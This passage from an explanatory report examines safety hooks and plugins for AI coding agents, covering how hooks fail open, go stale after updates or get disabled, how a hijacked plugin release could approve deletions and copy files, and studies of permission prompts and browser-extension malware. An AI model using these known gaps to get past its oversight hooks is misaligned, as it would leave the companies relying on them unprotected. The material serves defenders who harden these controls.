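Configuration mistakes can also disable hooks. Copilot drops a malformed entry in a hook file, records the error and loads the other entries. But if the hooks are written directly into the main settings file, one malformed entry causes Copilot to reject all of them. A typo in a code-formatting hook could then disable a safety hook in the same file. Keeping the safety hook in its own file avoids this.

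### One plugin in several frameworks

A security team whose employees use different agents would want to write its deletion hook only once, and vendors have made this easier. Cursor can load hooks written for Claude Code. Copilot CLI reads hooks from Claude Code's project settings and translates the tool names. Codex provides some of the same background information to plugin hooks so that existing hooks work.

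The frameworks handle the hook's answer differently. When the deletion hook returns "ask", Claude Code and Copilot CLI prompt the user, while Copilot's cloud agent treats it as a refusal because no user is there. Cursor's general hook, which runs before any tool, accepts "ask" but doesn't enforce it, although a separate hook for terminal commands does support it. The May version of Codex didn't support "ask", so it marked the hook as failed, reported an error and continued with the tool call.

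So a hook that reliably triggers an approval prompt in Claude Code could let deletions through in Codex, even without an attacker or a bug in the hook. The team might not notice, because the plugin would install normally and the hook would run. Returning "deny" is safer across these frameworks, but it would also block deletions that an employee wanted to approve.

The same problem affects exit codes. A hook that exits with code 1 and no decision does not block the call in Claude Code, but blocks it in Copilot CLI. Compatibility means that a framework can run the hook, but does not guarantee that the control will work, so the team would have to test it in each framework.

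### Reviewing hooks when they change

Codex doesn't run a hook from a user, project or plugin until the user has reviewed it and marked it as trusted. Installing a plugin doesn't make its hooks trusted. If a hook's definition changes later, Codex skips the hook until the user has reviewed it again. Browsers generally don't have this check for ordinary extension updates.

This gives some protection against subversion. If an attacker took over a plugin and changed its hook's definition, the new hook wouldn't run straight away on every machine, and a careful user might notice the change.

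The drawback is that a legitimate change also disables the control until the user reviews it. Suppose the security team releases an improved deletion hook on Monday, and 300 of its 1,000 employees ignore the request to review it. Those 300 machines now have no working deletion hook, not even the imperfect one they had on Sunday. OpenAI says that Codex prints a warning at startup when hooks need review, so the employees can fix the problem, but the security team may not know that they haven't.

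Managed hooks avoid the delay because Codex trusts them under the organisation's policy. The administrator is then responsible for checking changes, and is usually better placed to judge them than 1,000 employees are. However, Codex doesn't deliver the scripts that managed hooks run, so the organisation has to install and update them itself. OpenAI's May documentation doesn't state what happens to a tool call if the script is missing.

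If the name or command of a project's hook changes, Gemini CLI treats the hook as new and warns the user before running it. In interactive sessions, Claude Code asks users to trust a folder before it runs hooks from any settings file. In unattended sessions, it treats the folder as trusted without asking, so hooks that came with a stranger's project can run. Anthropic advises people to review a project's settings before running Claude Code on it unattended.

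### A warning that doesn't reach the security team

Most of these frameworks give some sign when a hook fails. But the notices described here mostly appear in the agent's session or in a log on the same machine, where the security team won't see them. An employee who sees one may not know what the hook was for, or may be glad that the prompts have stopped.

The company therefore doesn't learn of the failure unless the employee reports it or the company collects the warnings centrally. Copilot's cloud agent makes collection harder because, when a job ends, it discards the files that hooks wrote. To keep a record, the company has to send it elsewhere while the job is running, and may need to change the agent's network restrictions first.

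Some failures leave even less evidence. Recent versions of Claude Code limit how many hooks the skills from one source can register. A skill that exceeds the limit still runs, but without any of its own hooks. Anthropic directs users to a debugging log to find out whether this has happened. Someone who expected the skill to run a security check would have little reason to look there.

The absence of a failure notice is also weak evidence that a hook is working. If the plugin isn't installed or the filter never matches, the hook doesn't run and so can't report an error. To confirm that it works, the security team would need something like a regular record from each machine showing that the hook received a harmless test call and responded correctly.

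### Differences between the documentation and the software

An August 2026 bug report on Cursor's forum, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, illustrates why that signal would be useful. A user of Cursor's command-line agent on Windows had set up personal hooks to keep the agent out of a folder and configured them to fail closed. The user reports that the agent read files in the folder anyway, because the hooks never ran. The same script correctly returned a refusal when the user gave it a sample request by hand.

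This single unconfirmed report can't show how common the problem was. But it is consistent with the fact that failing closed helps only after the framework has tried to call the hook. The experiments by Xia and colleagues are stronger evidence that frameworks can depart from their intended behaviour.

Documentation that is accurate for the latest version can also be wrong for the version on a particular machine. Claude Code's option to fail closed requires version 2.1.295 or later, so a company can't rely on it on laptops running older versions. The documentation also doesn't include how many hook authors have turned the option on. If most people keep the defaults, most hooks in Claude Code and Cursor will fail open, whatever the vendors recommend for security.

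A company can test some of this on its own machines. Anthropic suggests testing a fail-closed hook by asking the agent to run a harmless command while the hook's script is missing. Claude Code should block the command. The test is simple enough to repeat after each update to the framework or the plugin, and on each operating system that employees use. It should also be run in a cloud session if employees are allowed to start one.

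## Updates, caches and the copy that runs

A successful test on one laptop covers only that laptop's copy of the plugin, and other machines may have different copies. A plugin's code exists in at least three places: the repository where reviewers read it, the marketplace that offers it, and the disk of every machine that runs it. Reviewers may have approved version 1.4.0 of the deletion plugin, while the marketplace offers 1.4.1 and a laptop last updated in the spring still has 1.2.0. A session that began before the latest update may also be running older code than the copy on disk.

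These differences arise even without an attacker, because the code is copied from one place to the next and any step can be delayed. Until a machine updates, it keeps flaws that the author has already fixed, and after it updates, it may run code that nobody at the company has read.

### Updates in Chrome and WordPress

A developer starts an extension update by uploading a new version to the Chrome Web Store. Review can take from hours to several days, according to *How Chrome Extension Auto-Updates Work* (Bushe, 2025). The developer can then release the version gradually, so some users get it days after others.

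Chrome usually finds a new version of an extension within a few hours, but can't install it until the extension is idle, which mainly means that its background code has stopped running and none of its own pages, such as an options page, is open. Google warns that if events keep waking the background code, the update may have to wait until the browser restarts. A protective extension that checks everything its user does online could easily be that busy, so its fixes might arrive later than those of an extension people rarely use.

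Extension authors can shorten the wait for an update by having the extension request an update check from Chrome and then reload itself to install the new version. Google shows them how many daily users are on each version. If a release turns out badly, they can return to the previous published version without another review. Google's *What's new in Chrome extensions* dates this option to 2024.

Google can reject a release during review. If an update adds permissions that trigger a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. According to Google's older guide *Auto update*, each new version must also be signed with the same private key as the installed one. This blocks updates from people who don't have the key, but not a harmful release from someone who does.

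Besides pinning an extension to one version, a company administrator can host a separate copy and have Chrome fetch updates from there instead of the store. The company then decides when each release arrives, but it also has to watch for the author's security fixes.

WordPress leaves more to the site's owner. A site normally checks for new plugin versions twice a day, but by default it installs them only when an administrator asks. Administrators can turn on automatic updates for individual plugins. WordPress.org, which runs the official directory, can close a plugin to new downloads, but sites that already have the plugin keep running it. In serious cases, WordPress.org can also push a corrected release to sites that never turned on automatic updates, as it did when cleaning up the compromised Essential Plugin collection.

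### How Claude Code stores plugins

When someone installs a plugin from a marketplace, Claude Code usually copies it into a local cache with a separate directory for each version. One exception is a plugin in a marketplace on the user's own disk. Claude Code reads it from its original folder, so edits take effect at the next session or reload.

According to Anthropic, automatic updates to the cached copy are on by default for most of its official marketplaces and for marketplaces a user adds from a claude.ai account, and off for all others. A company that puts its deletion plugin in its own ordinary marketplace therefore has to make sure someone turns automatic updates on.

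Even then, Claude Code refreshes the marketplace and downloads any new version after a session starts, but that session keeps using the version it has already loaded. The user sees a notice with a command for reloading plugins. If they ignore it, the new hook starts working in their next session.

Claude Code deletes the old version of a plugin roughly 14 days after an update, which gives open sessions time to finish. If a session stays open longer, a hook's script might disappear while the hook is still registered. By default, a hook with a missing script fails open.

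Some commands and settings seem to update or install a plugin when they don't. Updating a marketplace from the command line refreshes its catalogue but leaves the installed plugins at their current versions. A project's shared settings can enable a plugin for everyone on the project, but each person still has to install it. Anthropic's development kit skips a plugin whose folder doesn't exist and continues the session, so Anthropic advises developers to check which plugins loaded.

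An update can also deliver a copy that doesn't work. Many plugins rely on packages by other authors, and Claude Code installs some of these again for each new version of the plugin. Anthropic says that if the installation fails or takes longer than 60 seconds, Claude Code loads the plugin anyway and records a warning in its debugging output. A deletion hook that needed the missing package would probably crash and then fail open, unless its author had designed it to fail closed.

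A user's choice to enable or disable a plugin survives updates and reinstallation. This is reasonable for most plugins, since an author shouldn't be able to turn one back on against the user's wishes. But if 20 employees turned off the deletion plugin in October because it prompted too often, and the security team fixed that in November, the new release won't turn the plugin back on for them.

Renaming a plugin can also disable it. Claude Code can carry a user's settings over to the new name, but the user must reinstall a plugin that comes from a remote source such as GitHub, according to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*. A security team that renames such a plugin could lose the control on every machine where nobody reinstalls it.

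### What a version pin fixes

Pinning a plugin keeps it at one version until someone deliberately changes it. Claude Code has two ways to do this, and their effects are quite different.

An author can pin a plugin by giving it a version number. Claude Code compares the available version with the installed one and skips the update if they match. If the author fixes the deletion hook but forgets to change the version from "1.4.0", existing users keep the old code, and anyone who tries to update sees a message that they are "already at the latest version".

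If an author fixes a plugin without changing its version number, a machine that installs it for the first time afterwards may get the fixed code under the old number. Two laptops can then both report version 1.4.0 but run different hooks, so a company can't rely on version numbers alone to find the unprotected ones. If the plugin comes from a code repository, the author can avoid this problem by leaving out the version number, because Claude Code then treats every new commit, or saved change, as a new version. But then every change, including careless ones, goes out to users.

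A marketplace owner can instead pin the code itself to an exact commit or to a digest, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If a downloaded archive doesn't match its digest, Claude Code refuses to install it. Someone who takes over the plugin author's account can publish a new release, but can't change the code that the pin selects.

The protection a pin gives depends on who controls the marketplace entry. If the plugin's author also runs the marketplace, an attacker who can change the plugin may also be able to change the pin. A pin therefore protects a company better in a marketplace that the company runs itself.

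A company can also pin a plugin by accident. Some companies run automated work in containers, which are environments packaged in advance. Claude Code disables automatic updates for marketplaces built into a container, so their plugins stay the same until an administrator rebuilds the container. Blocking a marketplace has a similar effect, because Claude Code will no longer install or update plugins from it. This blocks the author's fixes as well as any malicious release.

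According to Augment Code's *Automatic Updates*, the company's command-line agent, Auggie, upgrades itself without a prompt when a person is using it interactively. It never does so in automated runs, so that scripts keep their chosen version. If an upgrade fails, Auggie continues with the old version. A developer's laptop and their company's automated jobs can therefore run different versions of the same agent.

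An organisation can set a minimum and maximum version of Claude Code, and a copy outside that range exits at startup, according to Anthropic (2026). Users will therefore notice when their copy is outdated, but the rule doesn't cover the plugins that Claude Code loads.

### Reported failures

There is no well-documented public case of a vendor both confirming why a plugin's hooks went stale or stopped loading after an update and releasing a fix. Several reports cover part of such a case.

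The closest case is a fault in Claude Code. After Claude Code rebuilt its record of plugins, those that followed a branch, a line of development in a code repository, silently stopped receiving updates. Any hooks in those plugins would have gone stale too, though the fault wasn't specific to hooks. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.152, according to claudekit's summary of the release notes. Anthropic's changelog also lists a fix for marketplace updates that failed to bring in code from repositories nested inside the main one.

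A plugin's hooks can fail to load even when no update is involved. In *Cursor CLI ignores hooks from marketplace plugin*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that a plugin's hooks ran in the editor but not in the command-line agent. Cursor's staff called this "a confirmed bug". The hooks worked when the user stored them in the project. A company that tested the plugin only in the editor would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

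Two further reports come from the plugin developer MadAppGang, and Anthropic has not confirmed either. MadAppGang's *Claude code plugin bug* (2026) describes a failed marketplace refresh that left a plugin's hooks unable to run, even after reinstallation. The developer also examined a machine on which 21 projects used the same plugin. Three of the projects had version 4.0.2 installed, but all 21 loaded version 2.0.0 from one project's cached copy. If that is accurate, the list of installed versions can be wrong even when the plugin's author has numbered every release properly.

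These reports can't show how often hooks go stale. The lack of a well-documented case is weak evidence that stale hooks are rare, because an old hook usually runs without an error, so its user has nothing to report.

### A fix published on 2 November

Suppose version 1.4.0 of the company's deletion plugin fails to recognise one common way of deleting a folder. The security team has already turned on automatic updates for its marketplace, and it publishes version 1.4.1 on the morning of Monday 2 November 2026. The numbers are invented, but the delays are consistent with Anthropic's description of updates.

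| Machines | Situation | When the fix starts working |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | The employee starts a session on Monday afternoon and another on Tuesday | Tuesday 3 November |
| 150 | The employee keeps a session open from the previous week | By Friday 13 November |
| 50 | The agent runs in a prebuilt container | Monday 16 November, when the team rebuilds it |
| 80 | The employee has turned automatic updates off | When the employee updates by hand |
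| 20 | The employee disabled the plugin in October | When the employee enables it again |

On Tuesday evening, 300 machines still lack the fix. Of these, 280 run the old hook and 20 run no hook. After the team rebuilds the containers on 16 November, 100 machines still lack the fix and will stay that way until an employee acts.

The old hook on the 280 machines misses only the kind of deletion that version 1.4.1 was meant to catch, so these machines would pass a test that used any other kind. To find them, the team has to test that particular deletion.

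Now suppose an attacker had taken over the plugin's publisher account and the release on 2 November was malicious. It approves every deletion and copies the company's files elsewhere. The security team discovers this on Thursday 5 November.

By then 700 machines have run the attacker's code. The 280 slower machines still have version 1.4.0, which misses one kind of deletion but otherwise works as intended, and the 20 with the plugin disabled have run neither version. The employees who turned off automatic updates against the team's wishes have unintentionally protected their files.

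The team publishes a clean version on Thursday afternoon, but it has to reach the 700 machines by the same route. A session that loaded the malicious hook on Wednesday can keep running it until somebody reloads the plugins or closes the session. The clean version also can't recover files the attacker has already copied.

### How long to wait

A company that waits before installing each release has time to find bad releases but stays exposed to known flaws for longer. If the deletion plugin has six security fixes a year and the company holds each one for seven days, its machines spend 6 × 7 = 42 days a year with a flaw that the plugin's author has already fixed.

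The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly somebody detects a malicious release. If detection takes three days, a seven-day wait keeps the release off all the company's machines. If it takes 30 days, the wait only postpones the damage, unless the company uses the week to read the code. A company that waits without reading the code relies on other people to install the release first or inspect it. If every user waited a week and nobody inspected anything, the wait would only delay the attack.

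The case for pinning and reviewing the deletion hook is fairly strong. The hook is short and rarely needs to change, so somebody can read the differences between two versions in minutes. A malicious hook is also more dangerous than an outdated one, because it can do anything its user can, while an outdated hook misses some deletions.

The case for pinning a plugin to one version is weaker when the plugin depends on a frequently updated list of known threats, because the list loses value every day. It is also weaker when attackers are likely to study a published fix to learn what the old version misses. A company that pins its plugins therefore needs a way to approve an urgent fix on the same day.

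The framework can change even when the plugin is pinned. If a new version of the framework gives the agent a tool that the hook's filter doesn't include, the control gets weaker even though its code is the same. A pin can also hide neglect, because an installed copy looks much the same whether a company is holding it back on purpose or its author has abandoned it. Hsu and colleagues found that about 60% of Chrome extensions had never received an update.

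A company can reduce both risks by giving new releases to a small group first. Anthropic describes doing this with two marketplaces, one for a "stable" version and one for the "latest". If 50 of the 1,000 machines used the latest version, a malicious release would reach at most those 50 before the team approved it for the rest. The two marketplaces must offer different version numbers, or Claude Code will treat the releases as identical and skip the update.

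The small group helps only if somebody is watching it. A malicious hook that still prompted correctly about deletions would look normal to all 50 employees, so the team would also have to read the code or monitor what the plugin sends over the network. After approving a release, the team should compare a digest of the hook's files on each machine with the approved digest, since the version number may be wrong. It also needs to make sure old sessions are closed or reloaded, because the files on disk may be newer than the hook that is running.

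## Studies of permissions and the people who grant them

An update can change what a plugin may do as well as how it works. People call this permission creep, but they use the term for three different problems:

- An author asks for too much at installation. A colour picker that requests the user's browsing history would be an example.
- An author asks for more in a later version.
- The host program, such as the browser or the agent framework, adds new abilities to a permission that users have already granted.

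When the host adds abilities to an existing permission, users may get no prompt, because the plugin's own list of permissions hasn't changed. According to Palant, who writes about browser extension security, an extension with access to a website can fetch data from the site through the user's logged-in account, see when the user opens the site's pages, and run code inside them. If a browser maker added another ability to this permission, every extension with that permission would gain the ability. Similarly, if a framework that had only let hooks block tool calls began letting them rewrite calls too, every installed hook would gain that power.

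Researchers have mostly studied what authors request, which is easier to count.

### Permissions that extensions request but don't use

In *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022) compared the permissions requested with the code across most of the Chrome Web Store. In December 2019 they downloaded 136,018 browser extensions, 17,566 apps (standalone programs that ran in Chrome) and 17,343 themes (which change the browser's appearance).

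To find which browser functions each permission unlocks, they first generated test extensions with different permissions and checked which functions ran. They then read each extension's manifest for the permissions it requested and searched its code for calls to the matching functions. They classed an extension as potentially overprivileged if it requested at least one permission and its code never called a matching function.

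By this test, 55,548 browser extensions, or 40.8%, complied with least privilege. The paper's abstract gives the share as 39.8% and its introduction as 37.8%, but the counts in its results work out to 40.8%. The 80,470 extensions that didn't comply had more than 900 million downloads in total. Among apps, 54.7% complied, as did nearly all themes, since a theme shouldn't need any permissions.

Some of the unused permissions were powerful. Of the 18,991 extensions that requested access to cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, 12,174 never used it. Another 3,139 had an unused permission to manage other extensions, which includes uninstalling them. If an attacker took over one of these, a protective extension in the same browser would be at risk even if its code was sound.

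Many developers who requested permissions their extensions didn't use were probably just confused. The most common unused permission was "tabs", in 56,463 extensions. Chrome requires it only for a few details, such as a tab's address and title, while more than 80 other tab functions work without it. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), based partly on interviews with 19 phone app developers, found that some included extra permissions because they misunderstood what a permission covered or because someone else's code required it. The 21 extension developers in *I have no idea how to make it safer* often recognised the risks but lacked the knowledge, resources or incentives to reduce them. Agent skills can also request excessive permissions, which were among the weaknesses researchers looked for in a scan of 31,132 skills.

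The 40.8% figure could be too high or too low. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues used static analysis, which means reading code without running it. This misses calls that an author has disguised, code that an extension downloads later, and code that it generates as it runs, so some extensions that looked overprivileged may have been using all their permissions. About 24% of the browser extensions declared a setting that could allow generated code.

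The test finds permissions that an extension doesn't use, but it misses those that the extension uses and shouldn't have. An extension counted as compliant if it requested access to every website and nothing else, or if its code called each permitted function once, whether or not its task required that.

Palant has a more favourable view of extension authors. He can think of only one extension that requested too many privileges, and he argues that popular extensions request many privileges because they need them to be useful. In his survey, 19.1% of all extensions requested access to every website, compared with 33.7% of those with at least 10,000 users. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) found broad website access in about 35% of extensions for both Chrome and Firefox.

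These findings can both be right, because Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues mainly counted unused functions, while Palant asked whether extensions need wide access to websites. If Palant is right about popular extensions, removing every unused permission would still leave many of them able to read almost everything their users do online.

### Growth over time

The best data on how permissions grow come from Android phone apps and are now a decade old. For *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, Taylor and Martinovic (2016) took seven snapshots of the store over 20 months, ending in June 2016. They counted only permissions that guard sensitive data, such as a user's contacts or location.

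In an average quarter, 13.2% of updated apps added at least one such permission, while 7.9% removed at least one. Only about 14% of apps were updated in a given quarter, so fewer than 2% of all apps added one. The average number of permissions rose slowly, from 5.1 to 5.5 for apps with over a million downloads and from 3.47 to 3.50 for the least popular apps.

Developers also reversed many of their permission changes. Permission to write to the user's calendar was both the most frequently added and the most frequently removed, and in 7,574 cases an app added it and later dropped it. Taylor and Martinovic thought this suggested confusion about which permissions apps needed.

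Android apps could also gain permissions through updates without users seeing it. If a user had accepted one permission in a group, Android automatically granted any others in that group that an update requested. An app with access to a phone's approximate location could therefore get the precise location without asking the user again.

This is strong evidence that permissions grew on balance in one store at one time, because the snapshots covered nearly every app. It is much weaker evidence about extensions, which have different permissions and update rules. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues downloaded Chrome's extensions again after six months and found nothing new, but they compared totals instead of following each extension, so permissions added by some authors could have been offset by those others removed.

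### Chrome's rule for new permissions

Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, from the open-source project on which Chrome is based, explains how Chrome decides whether an update needs the user's approval. Chrome records every permission the user has granted an extension and not revoked. When an update arrives, Chrome compares the warnings for those permissions with the warnings for the new version. If the new version needs a new warning, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the change and turn the extension back on.

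Some additions don't trigger this. Chrome has no warning for permissions classed as harmless. It also ignores a request that a wider permission already covers, so an extension with access to all of Google's sites can add Google Maps without a prompt. And if the user accepted a permission in version 1 and the developer dropped it in version 2, the developer can restore it in version 3 without asking again. The rule was still in force in February 2025, when Oliver Dunk answered a question about it in Lobanov's *Extension new permissions* (2025), a thread on Chrome's mailing list for extension developers.

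The rule is a good defence against some kinds of subversion. An attacker who takes over an extension with narrow access can't widen that access without being noticed. But the rule can also leave a protective extension switched off after a legitimate update.

IronVest's *Why did Chrome disable the extension?* explains that an update to the security extension added two permissions, one to check downloaded files for malicious content and the other to scan the user's other extensions. Chrome then disabled IronVest for each user until they approved the change. Users who ignored the notice lost the protection they already had and didn't get the new checks. As with a failed hook, the notice goes to the user, and a company's security team may not hear about it.

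Chrome may disable an extension even when its permissions haven't changed. Chromium describes this as a known problem for people who use several computers. If an extension updates before a user signs in to a second computer, Chrome on that computer may only have a record that the user approved the old version. It can't tell whether the new version needs more permissions, so it disables the extension to be safe.

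The Firefox team instead considered keeping the installed extension enabled while an update waited for approval. In a design discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker about eight years ago, a participant recalled an agreement to do this. A protective extension would then keep working, but without the fixes in the new version. For most safety controls this seems better than disabling them, since an outdated control usually still catches some problems.

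### Why the rule rewards asking early

An extension author who asks for a new permission after release can lose many users. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update to his extension for watching videos with other people. He wanted to let a website open two pop-up windows, but the permission he needed also covered the camera, microphone and location. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change. He lost 50,000 users in a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on a normal day. Maddock suspected that many of them had stopped using the extension long before and that the request reminded them they had it.

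If he had requested the permission in the first version, his existing users would not have needed to approve anything. Chrome's rule therefore gives developers a reason to request at installation any permission they might need later. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues suggest this may partly explain the unused permissions they found. They also point out that an update can start using such a permission without a new prompt, because the user has already accepted it. An attacker who bought the extension could do the same.

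None of these studies measured how many extension authors ask for permissions early for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown. The incentive is still awkward because it moves the decision to when the user knows least about the extension.

Optional permissions reduce the problem. An extension can request one when the user first needs a feature, and adding one in an update never causes Chrome to disable the extension. Maddock switched to this approach. Optional permissions work less well for protection that has to run from the start. In another discussion on Mozilla's tracker, the developer of a malicious-site blocker complained that users now had to press a button after installation to grant access. If they missed the button, the blocker might not work at all.

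### Whether people notice and understand prompts

All of these rules rely on users' ability to judge a request. The best-known early study, *Android Permissions* (2012) by Felt, Ha and colleagues, found that few could. It surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know that permissions existed.

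Those results come from a time when Android showed the whole list of permissions before installation. Android later moved requests to the moment of use, but this did not solve the problem. Taylor and Martinovic cite an experiment by Eling and colleagues in which 40.4% of users kept accepting intrusive and unnecessary requests that appeared while they were using an app. More encouragingly, Felt and colleagues found that about a fifth of their laboratory group could give details of a time when they had cancelled an installation over permissions. The researchers thought such people might protect others by writing reviews.

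The closest evidence for browser extensions is a survey of 353 users, most of them young and well educated, reported in *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021). When shown a typical Chrome permission dialogue, only 34.8% remembered having seen one like it. Although 85% of the participants used an ad blocker, only 41 people correctly said that an ad blocker could read passwords. Another 142 said it couldn't, and most of the rest didn't know.

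The researchers then tested whether the dialogues helped. Participants judged whether an extension could do five things, such as replace adverts or read passwords, before and after seeing a dialogue from Chrome, Firefox or Safari. On a scale from −5 to +5, the median score rose from 2 to 3. Safari's dialogue did worst, although it was the only one that explicitly mentioned passwords. This is possibly because it told people that an extension could read pages but not that it could change them, and four of the five questions were about changing or blocking something.

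People may also misidentify the program that is asking for permission. Harbach and Johnson (2026), in *Who am I Talking to?*, surveyed 4,400 people in one study and 3,057 in another. In the first study, participants looking at screenshots correctly identified which program was responsible for a prompt or other part of the screen 55% of the time on desktop computers and 53% on phones. In the second, a "Security & Privacy" label on Android's permission prompts didn't improve the results. Harbach and Johnson did not test whether these mistakes lead to worse decisions. But an employee who thinks the agent, rather than a safety plugin, triggered an approval prompt may treat it as a routine question.

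*"Shhh...be Quiet!"* (2021) reports from Chrome's own data that users granted only 10% of requests to send notifications on desktop and 21% on Android. Users usually lose nothing by refusing notifications, but refusing an extension's permissions means going without the extension.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

An agent's permission prompts are closer to the second case, because a refusal holds up work the user asked for. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97%.

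A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of an agent's requests are safe, someone who reads every request carefully should approve about 97% of them. To measure whether people notice the dangerous requests, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous.

In an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six that the classifier would have allowed.

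Fatigue was part of the reason. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on they missed roughly five out of six, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough by itself.

The study has clear limits. Anthropic published it to support making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk, and real users might do considerably better. The classifier did worse on a small set of 52 risky actions from real sessions at Anthropic, missing 17% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

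Even so, the result is bad news for the company with 1,000 machines. Suppose its agents attempt 100 mistaken deletions in a year and the hook prompts an employee each time. If employees did only as well as the testers, they would stop about 14, and the company would lose about 86 folders even though the hook worked correctly every time and nobody disabled, bypassed or subverted it.

A hook that blocks the worst deletions outright and asks about only a few others might do better. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so users don't approve everything. However, a user may reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they spotted a danger.

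Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

This is permission creep on the user's side, and it can happen without any plugin author requesting more permissions. It also weakens the fallback when a hook fails open, because Claude Code's ordinary permission check won't stop a deletion if the employee has already allowed such commands. Auto mode limits this by suspending the broadest rules, though they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

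### Why a safety plugin needs broad access

A protective extension usually needs broad permissions. Chrome has an option that gives an extension access to a page only when the user clicks its icon. This suits a tool that the user starts deliberately, but a malicious-site blocker has to check pages before the user knows anything is wrong. Kariryaa and colleagues found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions asked for access to data on all websites.

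Palant explains that a compromised extension could use the same access to read the user's email, send messages in their name, capture their passwords as they type, or change the destination of a bank transfer. The user would see no sign of the extension's requests to other sites.

Permissions also tend to bundle abilities that a protective extension needs with others that it doesn't. IronVest requested permission to manage extensions to scan them for threats, but the same permission lets an extension uninstall others. An attacker who took over IronVest could use this permission to remove the user's other protective extensions.

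A deletion hook needs much less access than this, and a sandbox could remove most of the excess. But the hook must still read every command that might delete something in order to check it, so a company can't hide those commands from it, even when they contain passwords or customers' names.

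## Measurements of browser extension stores and website plugins

A protective extension could do a lot of harm with the access it needs, but a company can't judge from that access how likely the harm is. Researchers have tried to estimate the likelihood by counting malicious and neglected plugins across whole stores. Store review seems to catch a lot of malware quickly, but what gets past it often stays available for months, and users' ratings rarely reveal it. None of the studies measured how often protective plugins in particular stop working or start harming their users.

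### Malware that gets past the first check

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes WebEval, the system Google built to detect malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store. Over three years, Google found 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all the extensions developers submitted, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. However, fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection infected over 50 million users.

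Those extensions were about 1% of the malware Google found. A store can therefore stop almost every malicious extension and still expose a huge number of people, because the harm depends on how many users install the ones it misses.

Jagpal and colleagues put WebEval's detection rate at 96.5%. Calculating this rate requires a list of all the malware there was to find. *You've Changed* (Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos, 2020) reports that Google built its list from experts' judgments and abuse reports, neither of which is public. A malicious extension that the experts missed and nobody reported wouldn't count against the system, so the true rate was probably somewhat lower.

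Websites can also look for malicious extensions. In *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale*, DeKoven, Savage and colleagues identified more than 1,700 at Facebook in six weeks. Each had different code, though some may have been variants of the same program. A website can detect only the extensions that affect it, so this number isn't comparable with Google's, but it suggests that a lot of malware was reaching users at the time.

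### How long malware stays available

Researchers outside Google have to rely on archives of the store. Hsu and colleagues used Chrome-Stats, a service that has recorded the store's contents once a day since July 2020. They found 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for containing malware, on average 380 days after their last update. One extension, last updated in December 2013, stayed in the store for eight and a half years before Google identified it as malware.

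Hsu and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, since an extension may have been malicious before its last update. That is usually right, but the figures could also be too high. Older extensions could download and run code from elsewhere, so some may have turned malicious long after their last update.

*Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) collected 366,617 extensions through its own daily crawl from March 2020 to March 2024. The median time from the release of the offending version to its removal was 282 days for malware and 743 days for extensions that Google removed for other policy violations.

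The figure for policy violations probably overstates how slowly Google acted. Many of these extensions were near-identical programs that show a wallpaper in each new tab, and Google had no rule against multiple extensions of this kind until June 2021. A wallpaper extension from 2019 might have spent two years in the store without breaking this rule. This objection applies less to the malware figure.

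Google removed half of all malware within 25 minutes, while other researchers found that it typically lasted most of a year. These findings differ partly because a crawler that visits once a day will almost never record an extension that Google removes after 25 minutes, so the outside researchers were mostly measuring malware that had survived the first check. The studies also cover different years, and the speed of Google's review may have changed in between.

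Pantelaios and colleagues found a similar split. The malicious versions they identified stayed online for 99 days on average, but some were removed within a week, and those that weren't could stay online for months. A company that waits seven days before installing each update would therefore avoid most of the versions that are removed quickly, but not the ones that last for months.

Hsu and colleagues also added up the users of the malware they counted and got 280 million. This is a count of installations rather than people, so someone with three malicious extensions would appear in the total three times. Google's user figure for an extension is the number of Chrome browsers that have it and have checked for updates in the past week. The average malicious extension had about 27,000 users and the average benign one about 11,000, but a few very popular extensions pull up both averages.

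### Comparing each version with the one before

Most of these methods examine an extension's current version. Pantelaios and colleagues instead looked for the moment when a harmless extension turned malicious, a change closer to what would happen if someone took over a safety plugin. They studied 922,684 versions of 209,653 extensions, collected over six years.

1. They looked for extensions whose ratings had been good and then suddenly fell, and whose reviews contained words such as "malicious" or "adware". After about two months spent reading the code changes in 200 candidates, they had confirmed 45 as malicious.
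2. For every update in the archive, a program compared the new version with the previous one and isolated the code that had changed. It then listed which of 55 browser functions the change involved. These were functions that malicious extensions often abuse, such as those for reading cookies or running scripts in web pages.
3. The program grouped updates whose lists were nearly the same, allowing a difference of at most three functions.
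4. The researchers inspected the groups that contained one of the known malicious extensions.

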